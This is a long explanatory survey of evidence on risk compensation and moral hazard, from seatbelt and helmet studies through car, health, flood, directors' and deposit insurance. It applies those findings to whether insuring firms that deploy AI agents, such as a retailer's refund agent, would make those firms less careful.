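Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 years of data, up to 2019, during which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary laws. They also used a newer statistical method, because the older one can give biased estimates when a law's effect differs between states or grows over time. Primary laws were still associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths. The estimates for secondary laws were smaller and depended on the method. In their year-by-year estimates, the benefit of primary laws was still about 8% four or more years after a law took effect. This is hard to reconcile with Wilde's theory, which predicts that riskier driving would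 have offset the gain by then.

Their main estimates again showed no significant rise in deaths outside cars. A few of their alternative calculations did:

- With logarithms, primary laws went with a rise of about 10% in the data to 1997, on weak statistical evidence. With data to 2019, the estimate was about 8% and no longer statistically significant.
- With logarithms and the newer method, secondary laws went with a rise of about 5%, again on weak evidence.
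- When larger states counted for more, upgrading from a secondary to a primary law went with a rise of about 14% in the data to 1997. With data to 2019, the rise was about 3% and not significant under the older method, but about 9% and significant under the newer one.

Anderson and colleagues accept that the population-weighted results are consistent with drivers taking more risks. Weighting by population is reasonable because it gives each person, rather than each state, equal weight.

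The main estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest rise in deaths outside cars. For primary laws over the whole period, the best estimate is a 4% fall in these deaths, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about an eighth. Even a rise of an eighth would add only about a third as many deaths outside cars as the laws prevented inside them. The data are therefore strong evidence that extra deaths outside cars don't cancel out the lives saved inside them, but only weak evidence against a small partial offset.

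Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts with and without belts, and those who started without one sped up after buckling up. In the Netherlands, Janssen asked people who habitually refused to wear belts to put them on for a 105 km motorway drive, and they drove faster. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, an account by one of the go-kart researchers, adds that the Dutch drivers followed other cars more closely and braked later. That researcher is convinced that risk compensation exists but does not cancel the benefits of protection. The Dutch drivers were a minority who disliked belts, and a slightly higher speed on one trip would not necessarily cause a measurable number of extra deaths.

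### Bicycle helmets

Opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets often argue that helmeted cyclists ride more dangerously. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, searched five research databases and found 23 studies with relevant data. Eighteen did not support the argument, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same British laboratory, supported it.

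In one study, Ian Walker (2007) rode a bicycle through two English cities, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without, and measured how much room passing drivers left. They came about 8.5 centimetres closer when Walker wore the helmet. Walker was the only rider, knew the hypothesis and used a commuting route, so small differences in riding could have affected the result. Olivier and Walter re-analysed the data and found that the difference came mainly from drivers who passed more than two metres away, where it hardly matters. Walker disputes the re-analysis. Olivier also co-wrote the review, so its criticism of Walker isn't independent of the re-analysis. The experiment tested how drivers behave around someone who looks protected, so it could not establish whether cyclists themselves take more risks.

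Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted 80 people with an eye-tracking device, mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. The researchers told participants that the helmet or cap was only a mount. Participants then pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen, deciding each time whether to risk bursting it. Those in helmets took more risks and scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking. Esmaeilikia and colleagues object that the paper doesn't explain how participants were assigned to groups, that the experimenters knew who was wearing what, and that a balloon game is weak evidence about cycling. They also argue that thrill-seeking is a stable trait that wearing a helmet shouldn't change.

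Even if the helmet result is right, it is poor evidence about the effects of insurance. The helmet offered no protection in the balloon game, so wearing it gave nobody a reason to take more risks. Gamble and Walker suggest that it unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind. Insurance does give a company a new financial reason to take risks, whether or not anyone feels safer.

Ten of the 23 studies linked helmets with safer riding, such as obeying traffic signals or staying sober. That doesn't prove that helmets make people careful, because careful people may be more likely to buy one. The opposite inference, that helmets make people take more risks, has a similar problem. A French study recorded helmeted men riding at 19.2 km/h and men without helmets at 16.8 km/h, and its researchers concluded that the helmeted men were riding faster because they felt safer. Radun, Radun and colleagues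 (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, point out that nobody had measured the men's speed before they got helmets, and that a man might put one on because he planned to ride fast. Of the 20 later publications they checked, 15 cited the French study as evidence of risk compensation.

Only three of the 23 studies measured the same cyclists with and without helmets, and all three were Norwegian field experiments. In two of them, people who usually wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while people who rarely wore them didn't change their speed. The Norwegian researchers saw this as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues count all three experiments against it, but that depends on a narrow definition, in which slowing down after taking a helmet off is not the same as speeding up after putting one on.

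That distinction matters for a helmet law, which makes new people wear helmets. It matters less for insurance, where the question is what a protected firm would do without its protection. If a retailer that has been insured for years would test its agent more without cover, that is moral hazard, even if nobody saw it become careless when it bought the policy. By that standard, the slower riders count as some evidence of compensation. In the third experiment, 31 people who didn't usually wear helmets rode downhill with and without one, before and after spending one and a half to two hours getting used to it. Wearing a helmet had no significant effect on their speed, but two hours may be too short to form a habit.

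### Racing cars and taxi brakes

Risk compensation is easier to find when drivers can feel the safety device working, or when they benefit from taking risks. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, which lets a driver steer while braking hard. In a trial, a Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet and kept the other cars otherwise identical. Vrolix reports that drivers with the new brakes went faster, took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more near misses. They had slightly more accidents than the other drivers, though the difference was not statistically significant. In Oslo, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes left a gap of 2.2 seconds to the car in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without.

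Races offer better data than ordinary roads, because the same drivers compete on the same tracks under similar conditions. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, using records that ran from 1972 to 1993 according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). They found strong support for the idea that drivers become more reckless as cars become safer. The offset was partial: accidents rose, but the chance of a driver being injured fell, according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*

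Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that accidents on the track increased after one major NASCAR safety rule, as did the danger to spectators and pit crews. This is the closest parallel to an unsafe agent, because people the rule didn't protect bore part of the extra risk. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average, which would mean that riskier driving fully offset the benefit to drivers.

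Racing drivers are unusual because their job is to trade safety for speed, but a firm in a competitive market may resemble them more than it resembles a commuter.

### Hedlund's four conditions, applied to a deployer

In a lecture on injury prevention published in 2000, James Hedlund proposed four conditions that help explain why people compensate in some cases and not others. As Vrolix describes them, people must notice the safety measure; it must affect them, either by making the task easier or by making them feel safer; they must have a motive to take more risk; and they must have enough control over their behaviour to do so. Anti-lock brakes in a taxi meet all four, since the driver feels the brakes, earns more by driving faster and chooses the speed. A seatbelt is less noticeable once it is on, and a commuter gains little from speeding.

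A firm that deploys an agent under an insurance policy seems to meet the conditions better than a belted driver does. It notices the cover because it chose the policy and pays the premium, and the cover directly reduces what a failure would cost it. Its motive is profit, as when the retailer saves wages by doing without clerks. It also controls settings such as the payment limit, the test budget and which refunds need approval.

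Unlike a driver, a firm is made up of many people, and the engineer who sets the payment limit may never have heard of the policy that the finance department bought. If so, cover would change decisions about budgets and staffing more than day-to-day engineering. An insurer can also limit the firm's control by requiring approval or testing as a condition of the policy, whereas a taxi driver has nobody in the car enforcing a following distance.

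Vrolix also reports that several researchers expect less risk compensation for measures that make accidents less severe than for measures that prevent them. A driver feels better brakes every day but notices an airbag only in a crash. Insurance is like the airbag in that it does nothing visible until there is a claim. This difference in visibility would matter most for decisions people make by habit or feel, and should matter less for a manager who uses a spreadsheet to compare the cost of clerks with the expected cost of errors.

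### Where the comparison with belts breaks down

A technical safeguard, such as the retailer's fraud filter, is the closest match to a seatbelt or a better brake. People may rely on it too much, as drivers have with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Vrolix describes a test-track study of 18 drivers in which those using the system responded to the brake lights ahead within a safe time about a third less often. In another study, four of twelve drivers hit the car in front when the system failed. A clerk who reviews an agent's refunds could become just as inattentive after the filter had caught every error for months.

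A seatbelt reduces the wearer's own injuries, while liability cover pays for injuries to others. A belted driver still has strong reasons to avoid a crash, including pain, the remaining chance of death and the legal consequences of hitting a pedestrian. A firm with full cover at a flat premium may lose little more than its reputation when its agent harms someone. The small effects found for belts could therefore understate how much more risk a firm would take if it had almost no financial stake in avoiding harm.

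Seatbelts also prevent deaths, so people can be safer overall even if they drive somewhat more recklessly. Insurance doesn't make an agent's mistake less harmful when it happens. It makes compensation more likely, which matters a great deal to a seller whose balance has disappeared, but it can reduce the number of mistakes only if the insurer's prices, advice or conditions change what the firm does. Otherwise, there is no reduction in mistakes to offset any drop in the firm's care.

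Car insurance is a closer parallel to protecting AI deployers from losses than a seatbelt is, because it pays for harm to others and insurers can reward careful customers. Cohen and Dehejia (2003) found that car insurance increased traffic deaths in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*.

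## Whether insured people and firms take less care

To reach that result, Cohen and Dehejia had to separate the effect of insurance on driving from the tendency of bad drivers to buy more insurance. Economists call this the identification problem, and it makes moral hazard hard to measure in any line of insurance.

In an invented example, 200 retailers run refund agents. The 100 that have tested their agents each have a 3% yearly chance of a serious fault, and the 100 that haven't each have an 8% chance. Eighty of the untested retailers buy insurance because they have the most to gain from it, but only 20 of the tested ones do. The 100 insured retailers can expect seven faults a year (80 × 8% plus 20 × 3%), and the 100 uninsured ones only four. Insured retailers have 75% more faults, even though insurance hasn't changed anyone's behaviour.

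Selection can also hide moral hazard. Suppose cautious firms are more likely to buy insurance, which economists call *advantageous selection*, and that 80 tested retailers and 20 untested ones buy it. If they behaved as before, they would expect four faults a year, against seven among the uninsured. If insurance makes them neglect their agents, and each agent's chance of a fault rises by three percentage points, they would expect seven as well. The two groups would then have the same expected number of faults, even though insurance had raised the insured group's by three quarters.

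Researchers get around the problem by studying insurance that people did not choose, such as cover that a state makes compulsory or an employer provides with a job. Failing that, they can follow the same drivers through years of claims and see whether those drivers become more careful when the next accident would cost them more.

### Traffic deaths after insurance became compulsory

By 1975, 22 US states required drivers to carry insurance, and by 1997, 45 did. Some drivers in those states would have bought a policy anyway, and others went on driving without one. Cohen and Dehejia focused on drivers who bought insurance only because the law required it. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1970 to 1998, leaving out states and years in which other changes to accident law could have distorted the results.

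Compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from an average of 12.9%. Using the changes in cover that these laws produced, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. That would be roughly 800 more deaths a year in a country with 40,000 road deaths. By contrast, the simple correlation between the share of uninsured drivers and deaths was weakly positive.

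The result held with controls for miles driven, average speed and alcohol consumption. The control for miles suggests that the newly insured drove less carefully, and did not just drive more. When the analysis covered only the four years around each law, the estimate had the same sign but was no longer statistically significant, which is unsurprising because this removed two thirds of the data.

The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. If 1% of drivers become insured and deaths rise by 2%, drivers who were average before must go from causing about 1% of deaths to about 3%. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that uninsured drivers are riskier than average. Even if the newly insured drivers had been three times as dangerous as average, insurance would have to make them two thirds more dangerous.

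The laws' overall effect on deaths is also inconclusive. A cut of 2.4 percentage points in the share of uninsured drivers should have raised deaths by almost 5%, but when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths with and without the laws, some methods showed an increase and others a decrease. The increase was clear only when they accounted separately for how states enforced the laws, and enforcement itself was associated with fewer deaths. They reason that people who stayed uninsured were now driving illegally and took more care to avoid attention, which would offset some of the harm. That is plausible, but they had no data on how those people drove.

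Cohen and Dehejia used industry estimates of how many drivers are uninsured, which are based on how many injury claims involve uninsured drivers compared with insured ones. If insurance makes people crash more, these estimates will overstate the share of drivers who are insured. Cohen and Dehejia point out that this error can't create the appearance of moral hazard where there is none, but it does make the size of the effect less certain.

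Two other studies of US states are broadly consistent with this. *On the Road Again* finds that between 1982 and 2006, a 1% higher state minimum for insurance cover was associated with about 0.1% more traffic deaths. A higher limit protects more of the driver's own savings from a lawsuit, and Trout similarly expects the size of moral hazard to depend mainly on policy limits. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) studies the laws by which 14 states and the District of Columbia let unauthorized immigrants get driving licences. Liability cover rose by 1%, insurance claims also rose, and California had more collisions, but the study found no link with deaths or the severity of claims. This is weak evidence about insurance, since a licence also lets people drive more, and more policies mean more claims even if nobody drives differently.

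Cohen and Dehejia could not say whether victims gained more from better compensation than they lost from the extra accidents. Victims would be worse off if policy limits were too low to cover their injuries, as they often are.

### Laws that limit what victims can claim

Cohen and Dehejia used the same data to study *no-fault* laws, which 16 states had adopted by 1975. Under the traditional rules, an injured person can sue whoever negligently caused the crash. Under no-fault, each driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of blame, and the law blocks lawsuits unless the injury is serious or expensive enough. The nearest equivalent for a deployer is a statute limiting its liability, since both take away part of the victim's claim.

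Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance, because most no-fault states had introduced both at the same time and a before-and-after comparison would not separate their effects. No-fault was associated with about 6% more deaths, equivalent to 2,400 to 3,200 lives a year nationwide, and the increase was larger in states with stricter limits on lawsuits. In the four years around each law, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

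Most of these drivers had insurance that paid the people they injured, so limits on lawsuits should have mattered little to them. If the 6% is right, they must have cared about what insurance didn't cover, such as higher premiums, awards above the policy limit and the unpleasantness of being sued. An insured deployer has similar worries, and a law limiting its liability could remove them.

Other studies disagree about whether no-fault insurance increases traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia's survey of the literature lists a 1982 study by Landes that found more deaths, and one by Zador and Lund (1986) that repeated Landes's analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Kochanowski and Young (1985) and Derrig and colleagues found no significant effect. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss tried to account for the possibility that states adopting no-fault already differed from the others, and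 found more deaths, an increase of 5.5% to 9.9% according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Premiums also rose faster in no-fault states, but that isn't evidence of worse driving. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (2010) attributes the growth mainly to medical costs. Injured people can run up larger bills when an insurer pays promptly, even if there are no more crashes. A rise in deaths is therefore better evidence of worse driving than a rise in claims. On balance, the studies suggest that no-fault modestly increases deaths, but they don't settle the question.

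### Claims histories and company cars

An insurer that raises the premium after a claim gives the driver more to lose from the next accident. In France, the standard formula multiplied the premium by 0.95 after a year without an accident and by 1.25 after an accident. A driver paying €1,000 therefore had €300 of next year's premium at stake (€1,250 minus €950). After one accident, the premium rose to €1,250 and the amount at stake rose to €375. If money affects how people drive, the driver should be a little more careful after an accident.

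Selection works in the opposite direction, because bad drivers tend to have repeated accidents. Researchers therefore have to separate changes in a driver's behaviour from lasting differences between drivers. Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet (2003) did this with French contracts and found no evidence of moral hazard. Chiappori and Salanié (2000) had also found none when they compared young French drivers at a single point in time. But an extra €75 is a small incentive for somebody who already risks injury in a crash, so a real effect could easily have been too small to detect.

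Later studies of the same kind did find moral hazard. Abbring, Chiappori and Zavadil (2008) found it by comparing the timing of accidents among Dutch drivers who had the same number of accidents in a year but faced different penalties for them. Dionne and colleagues (2012) found it in French data, using both the driver's place on the premium scale and the previous year's contract.

These studies are more informative about whether moral hazard exists than about how large it is. *Identifying Moral Hazard in Car Insurance Contracts* (Weisburd, 2012) measures its size using data from a large Israeli company that gave free car insurance to employees covered by a collective agreement. These employees drove their own cars, had a reduced deductible and paid no penalty after an accident. Colleagues on individual contracts bought policies from the same insurer, had a higher deductible and paid more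 to renew after a claim. Occupation determined who got the free policy, so people who expected to crash could not simply choose it.

People in different jobs might still drive differently. The employees with free cover were more often women and had slightly shorter commutes. Both differences should have made them safer, and they did have fewer accidents in their first year of cover. Their accident rate then roughly doubled, while the rate among employees who paid for their own cover hardly changed. Weisburd suggests that the employees with free cover took a year to understand how little an accident would cost them. If that is right, a study that follows new policyholders for only a few months may miss the effect.

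Drivers with free insurance also have more reason to report a scratched door, which would look like an extra accident. Weisburd therefore counted only collisions involving at least two cars. Counting every reported accident produced a much larger estimate, which shows how easily researchers can mistake extra claims for carelessness.

The final version, *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015), estimates that each US$100 taken off the cost of an accident raised the yearly chance of having one by 1.7 percentage points. That is an increase of about 10% on the average rate of 16.3%. Free cover reduced the cost of an accident by US$235 on average, so if the effect grows in proportion, the company's policy raised the yearly chance of an accident by about four percentage points. The 2012 draft estimated a larger effect, 3.4 to 3.7 points per US$100, but the final estimate still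 implies a substantial response to a fairly small sum.

### Why insured people still protect themselves

Weisburd expected the cost of an accident to influence drivers most where injuries were unlikely. In the draft, a lower cost per accident was associated with a statistically significant increase in collisions in car parks but not on the road. The comparison is only suggestive, because the estimate for road collisions was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

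First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own loss, but rarely for all of it. A health insurer can pay for heart surgery, but the patient still has the heart attack. Someone with flood insurance still has to move out and may lose things that money cannot replace. Liability insurance pays for harm to somebody else, so the policyholder may have nothing comparable left to lose. Drivers are in between, because a crash that injures a pedestrian can also injure the driver.

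Health insurance can have only a small effect on how much care people take, because they bear the physical harm themselves, and other effects of coverage can hide it. Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public insurance programme, at 65, whether or not they look after themselves. Dave and Kaestner (2009), in *Health insurance and ex ante moral hazard*, used this to separate two consequences of coverage. Insured people have less financial reason to prevent illness, but they also see doctors more often, and doctors tell them to exercise and stop smoking. After allowing for the doctors' influence, they found that insurance led older men to take less preventive care and behave less healthily. They also found that the doctors' advice worked, so a comparison of overall behaviour before and after 65 could show little change despite real moral hazard. An insurer that advises a deployer on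 testing might have the same offsetting influence.

People who buy flood insurance may be more careful than those who don't, as in the second group of retailers above. A homeowner who worries about flooding might both buy a policy and move the boiler upstairs. To prevent people from choosing whether to be insured, Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2020) ran a laboratory experiment in which insurance was mandatory and participants could pay to reduce the damage from a simulated flood. Insurance made people spend less on protection when floods were fairly likely, but not when floods were rare.

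One explanation is that people take little care against rare dangers even without insurance, so insurance can't reduce that care much. The same could be true of a retailer that has never imagined its agent draining every seller's account at once. Insurance would barely reduce its precautions against that, but could still weaken the routine testing it does to avoid ordinary mistakes. However, a laboratory flood involves small sums and no danger, and a firm with a risk department may not ignore rare losses as participants did.

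### Directors' insurance and leased taxis

There is less evidence on companies, because they negotiate their own insurance and seldom receive it by accident of law or occupation. The best-studied case is directors' and officers' insurance, which pays to defend and settle lawsuits against a company's leaders. Many of these suits come from shareholders who say the company misled them. The people who decided what to tell shareholders therefore seldom pay for the consequences themselves.

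Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, lawyers and others in the market for directors' and officers' liability insurance for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers considered a company's governance when setting the price, but did little afterwards to monitor the company or change its conduct. Baker and Griffith concluded that the insurance weakened the deterrent effect of shareholder lawsuits. The interviews are good evidence of what insurers did, but weaker evidence that directors behaved worse as a result, because nobody observed the same companies without cover.

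Share-price data have the same identification problem. *Managerial Opportunism?* (Chalmers, Dann and Harford, 2002) found that companies that bought more directors' cover when they first sold shares to the public did worse on the stock market over the following three years. The paper's explanation was that managers knew the shares were overpriced and bought more insurance because they expected trouble, which would be adverse selection. Insured managers becoming careless might produce the same pattern.

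Evidence from New York taxis comes closer to measuring care in a business. Schneider (2010) compared drivers who owned their cabs with drivers who leased them. Drivers who lease have less reason to protect the car, because someone else bears its loss in value. After allowing for observable differences, Schneider estimated that this weaker incentive raised the accident rate by 16%. Weisburd points out that drivers choose whether to buy or lease, so the estimate depends on how well Schneider accounted for differences between the people who make each choice. Dunham (2003) found that company fleet and rental cars lose value faster than private cars, but fleet cars differ from private cars in many ways, and Dunham treats the difference in value loss as an upper limit on moral hazard.

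The taxis also show that moral hazard can arise without an insurance policy. A retailer's employee is in much the same position as the driver of a leased cab if they set a refund agent's payment limit and their bonus depends on how many clerks the retailer can do without.

### How large the effect is, and when to expect a large one

The measurements are not directly comparable, because some are of deaths and others are of claims or precautions, but most show an effect in the same direction.

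| Setting | What reduced the person's stake | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drivers, 1970–98 | Compulsory insurance | 2% more deaths per percentage point fewer uninsured drivers | The laws themselves had no clear overall effect on deaths |
| US drivers, 1970–98 | No-fault limits on lawsuits | About 6% more deaths | Other studies range from fewer deaths to 9.9% more |
| US drivers, 1982–2006 | Higher compulsory minimum cover | 0.1% more deaths for each 1% | States that raise the minimum may differ in other ways |
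| Employees in Israel | Free cover from the employer | 10% more accidents per US$100 | Occupation may be related to driving |
| French drivers | Less to lose before a first accident than after it | None found in 2003, some in later work | The change in incentive was small |
| New York taxi drivers | Leasing the car instead of owning it | 16% more accidents | Drivers choose whether to lease |
| Older Americans | Medicare at 65 | Less prevention among men | Advice from doctors offsets part of it |
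| Flood experiment | Compulsory cover | Less protection, but only against likely floods | Small stakes in a laboratory |

The car studies suggest that people have more accidents when they have less money at stake, but the increase is usually far too small to suggest that they stop caring. The exception is Cohen and Dehejia's estimate for compulsory insurance, which, if it is right, implies that the newly insured became much more dangerous. Cohen and Dehejia note the contrast with the seatbelt findings and leave open whether it comes from the kind of loss involved or from details of the laws. The kind of loss is a likely reason, since a seatbelt doesn't change what a driver owes after hitting someone.

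No study has varied all the conditions that might make moral hazard large, so any prediction about deployers has to combine these results with the theory. Of these conditions, harm to others has the clearest logic behind it. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, from accidents that harm outsiders, who can't. Even a fully insured retailer will lose shoppers if its agent wrongly refuses refunds. Independent sellers who depend on the retailer's site for most of their income have less power to punish the retailer if its agent harms them.

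The effect should also be larger when the retention (the part of a loss the insured pays) is low. The Israeli drivers responded to differences of a few hundred dollars in the cost of an accident to them, and US traffic deaths rose with the minimum level of cover.

The remaining condition is that the insurer cannot see how much care its customers take. Car insurers in these studies mostly learned how careful a driver was from accidents, and an insurer that knew only how many faults a refund agent had caused would be in the same position. Some drivers now accept a device that records their braking and speed, and insurers of underground fuel tanks have based prices on the equipment a station installs. Whether an AI insurer's customers behave like the Israeli employees with free cover would depend heavily on whether the insurer can learn as much about an agent before it fails, and charge accordingly.

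## What happened when governments guaranteed bank deposits

Deposit insurance is a promise to repay a bank's depositors, usually up to a limit, if the bank fails. Governments have often charged banks a nearly flat premium for it. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation covers up to $250,000 per account. According to the policy brief *Stealing Deposits* (Jaremski and Calomiris, 2017), it guaranteed about $7 trillion in 2016 with a fund of $75 billion. Taxpayers stand behind the fund.

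Governments introduced deposit guarantees at different times, sometimes for only some of the banks in a town, so economists can compare banks that had a guarantee with banks that didn't. Such comparisons are hard to find for other kinds of business insurance.

### How a guarantee makes a bad gamble attractive

In a simple example, a bank has $100 of assets and owes its depositors $95. It can make a safe loan that returns $102, or take a gamble that returns $115 or $80 with equal chance. The gamble is a poor investment because it returns only $97.50 on average. The owners keep $7 from the safe loan. From the gamble, they keep $20 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, or $10 on average. Insured depositors get their $95 either way, because the insurance fund pays the missing $15 if the gamble fails. On average, gambling earns the owners an extra $3 and costs the fund $7.50.

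Uninsured depositors would bear that loss. If they could see that the bank was gambling, they would demand $110 back instead of $95, because an equal chance of getting $110 or $80 averages $95. The owners would then keep $5 half the time, or $2.50 on average, so they would make the safe loan and keep $7.

This works only if depositors can see what the bank is doing and react to it. Otherwise, a bank could promise to make the safe loan, agree to repay $95 and gamble anyway. If depositors assumed every bank would gamble and demanded $110, a safe loan returning $102 could not cover the debt, and the owners would do better to gamble. Uninsured depositors restrain a bank mainly because they can withdraw their money when they learn something alarming, but fully insured depositors have little reason to monitor the bank.

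In 1977, the economist Robert Merton showed that a deposit guarantee is equivalent to a *put option*, a contract that lets its holder sell something at a fixed price however little it is worth. When the gamble fails, the owners in effect sell the fund $80 of assets for the $95 that pays off the depositors. The owners keep any excess over $95, and the fund covers any shortfall. A wider spread of outcomes raises both amounts on average. A gamble that returned $125 or $70 would still average $97.50, but the owners would keep $15 on average and the fund would lose $12.50.

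In Merton's formula, the price of a deposit guarantee rises with the volatility of the bank's assets and with the bank's deposits relative to those assets. An insurance fund that charges every bank the same rate therefore gives the largest subsidy to banks that take big risks with little of their own money. So researchers check whether banks make riskier loans after a government introduces insurance, and whether they hold less *capital*, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

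### Evidence that insured banks took more risk

*Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. Banking crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, especially where institutions were weak and governments had stopped controlling banks' interest rates. The link was stronger where the scheme covered more of the deposits and where the government ran it. However, a government may introduce insurance because its banks are already in trouble, which makes it hard to tell from this comparison whether insurance causes crises.

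*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016), the study behind the policy brief, reduces this problem by examining about 11,000 US banks from 1900 to 1920. Eight states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. The schemes covered state-chartered banks, but the Supreme Court ruled that federally chartered national banks could not join, so insured and uninsured banks operated in the same places under the same economic conditions. The study compared changes in insured banks with changes in national banks in the same state, then subtracted the corresponding difference between state and national banks in neighbouring states without insurance.

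Insurance raised deposits at insured banks by about 31% and loans by about 25%, relative to this comparison. Cash fell by 3.5 percentage points as a share of assets, and capital by 2.6 points. Both changes made the banks more likely to fail. The timing also suggests that insurance was the cause. Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but these had no effect until the states passed new ones, and deposits in state banks jumped only once the schemes were running.

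Calomiris and Jaremski also tested whether insurance made depositors pay less attention to their banks' risks. Uninsured banks lost deposits when they had lent out more of their assets, held less capital or owned more foreclosed property, a sign of past bad loans. At insured banks, these warning signs had almost no effect on deposits, although depositors still responded a little to capital.

Much of the extra risk came from lending to farmers who were expanding while the First World War almost doubled crop prices between 1914 and 1919. Differences between counties in how much their crop prices rose explain between one third and two thirds of the effect of insurance. The insurance schemes failed when prices collapsed after 1920. The states had not guaranteed the insurance funds, and depositors lost money in every state with a scheme except Texas. A study of a period with few tempting risks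 might therefore find little moral hazard in a scheme that would do great damage in a boom.

Other researchers disagree about how much damage insurance did. Felipe Aldunate's *Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures* (2019) uses a similar method on the same eight states. It also finds that deposits moved to insured banks, but no overall effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski criticised an earlier draft for comparing only three pairs of states, one year before and one year after insurance began. This criticism may not apply to the published version, which covers more states. Calomiris and Jaremski also cite a study by Chung and Richardson that found no link between insurance and the total number of bank suspensions, but an unusual rise in suspensions caused by mismanagement. The evidence that insured banks attracted deposits is therefore stronger than the evidence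 that they failed more often.

*Deposit insurance and bank risk-taking* (Ioannidou and Penas, 2010) uses Bolivia's credit registry to compare individual loans made before and after the country introduced deposit insurance. Afterwards, banks were more likely to make loans that they themselves had rated as risky at the outset. These loans carried higher interest rates and defaulted more often. A rise in defaults alone could have been bad luck, but these banks knew the loans were risky when they made them. The study covers only one country, and other conditions may have changed at the same time.

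### Evidence that insurance can make banks safer

A government may rescue a failing bank even if it never promised to, and all of the bank's lenders may be counting on a rescue. Gropp and Vesala (2004), in *Deposit Insurance, Moral Hazard and Market Monitoring*, argue that a written promise to protect only small depositors can reduce moral hazard in this case, because it makes clear to the bank's other lenders that they are not protected.

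A study of 128 European banks from 1992 to 1998 found that banks had fewer problem loans and less volatile share prices when explicit deposit insurance was in place. Greece, Portugal and Sweden introduced it during that time, while Finland did so only in 1999. For smaller banks, the part of share-price volatility that general market movements did not explain was about 25% lower. Banks that held more than 12% of their country's banking assets showed no such change, presumably because their lenders still expected a rescue.

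The banks also increased their borrowing relative to their capital and shifted towards insured deposits, which offset part of the improvement. Sweden and Finland had banking crises in the early 1990s, so some of the apparent benefit may just be recovery. Gropp and Vesala got similar results when they repeated the analysis with only the four countries that had lacked insurance, but that doesn't rule out a recovery within those countries. Recovery doesn't as easily explain why risk fell most at banks with more *subordinated debt*, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors. Holders of this debt have the most reason to watch the bank once they stop expecting a rescue.

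Insurance can also prevent bank runs. A bank lends money for years but has to repay many depositors on demand, so even a sound bank can fail if enough of them panic and force it to sell its loans at a loss. Insured depositors have little reason to join a run, but uninsured depositors do, and they may run for poor reasons. Beck (2024) reports that banks that were the subject of negative tweets lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023.

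*How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) compared 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries during the calm years 2004–06 and the financial crisis of 2007–09. It classified countries by the insurance they had in 2003, so that emergency guarantees introduced during the crisis would not distort the comparison. Its main measure of safety was the z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital. The estimates imply that, in countries with generous insurance, z-scores were about 38% lower in the calm years and 25% higher in the crisis.

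Over the full six years, insurance made banks riskier, even though half of that period was an exceptionally severe crisis. In the World Bank's *Deposit Insurance and the Global Financial Crisis*, Demirgüç-Kunt, a co-author of both cross-country studies, adds that the stability that guarantees provide in a crisis is little comfort if they helped cause the crisis. But an average across individual banks may understate the value of preventing a system-wide panic.

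### What limited the damage

The bank in the example would stop gambling if its owners had more to lose or had to pay for the risk. The table shows how several arrangements would change the decision. The figures are averages and assume the bank pays nothing for insurance unless the table lists a premium.

| Arrangement | Owners keep from the safe loan | Owners keep from the gamble | Fund's loss if the bank gambles |
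|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance, no charge for risk | $7 | $10 | $7.50 |
| Owners put up $15 of the $100 instead of $5 | $17 | $15 | $2.50 |
| Fund charges a bank $7.50 if it gambles | $7 | $2.50 | $0 after the premium |
| $10 of the $95 is uninsured subordinated debt | $7 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Owners would also lose a business worth $10 if the bank failed | $17 | $15 | $7.50 |

*Capital requirements* make the owners put up more of their own money. In this example, they prefer the safe loan once they have supplied more than $11 of the $100. The early US schemes had minimum capital rules, but insured banks let their capital fall close to the minimum, which was often too low to keep them solvent. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013), published by the Banque de France, reports that banks reduced their spare capital after countries adopted insurance, and that a measure of their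 distance from default fell by 15%. Large banks and those that had already borrowed heavily did not respond.

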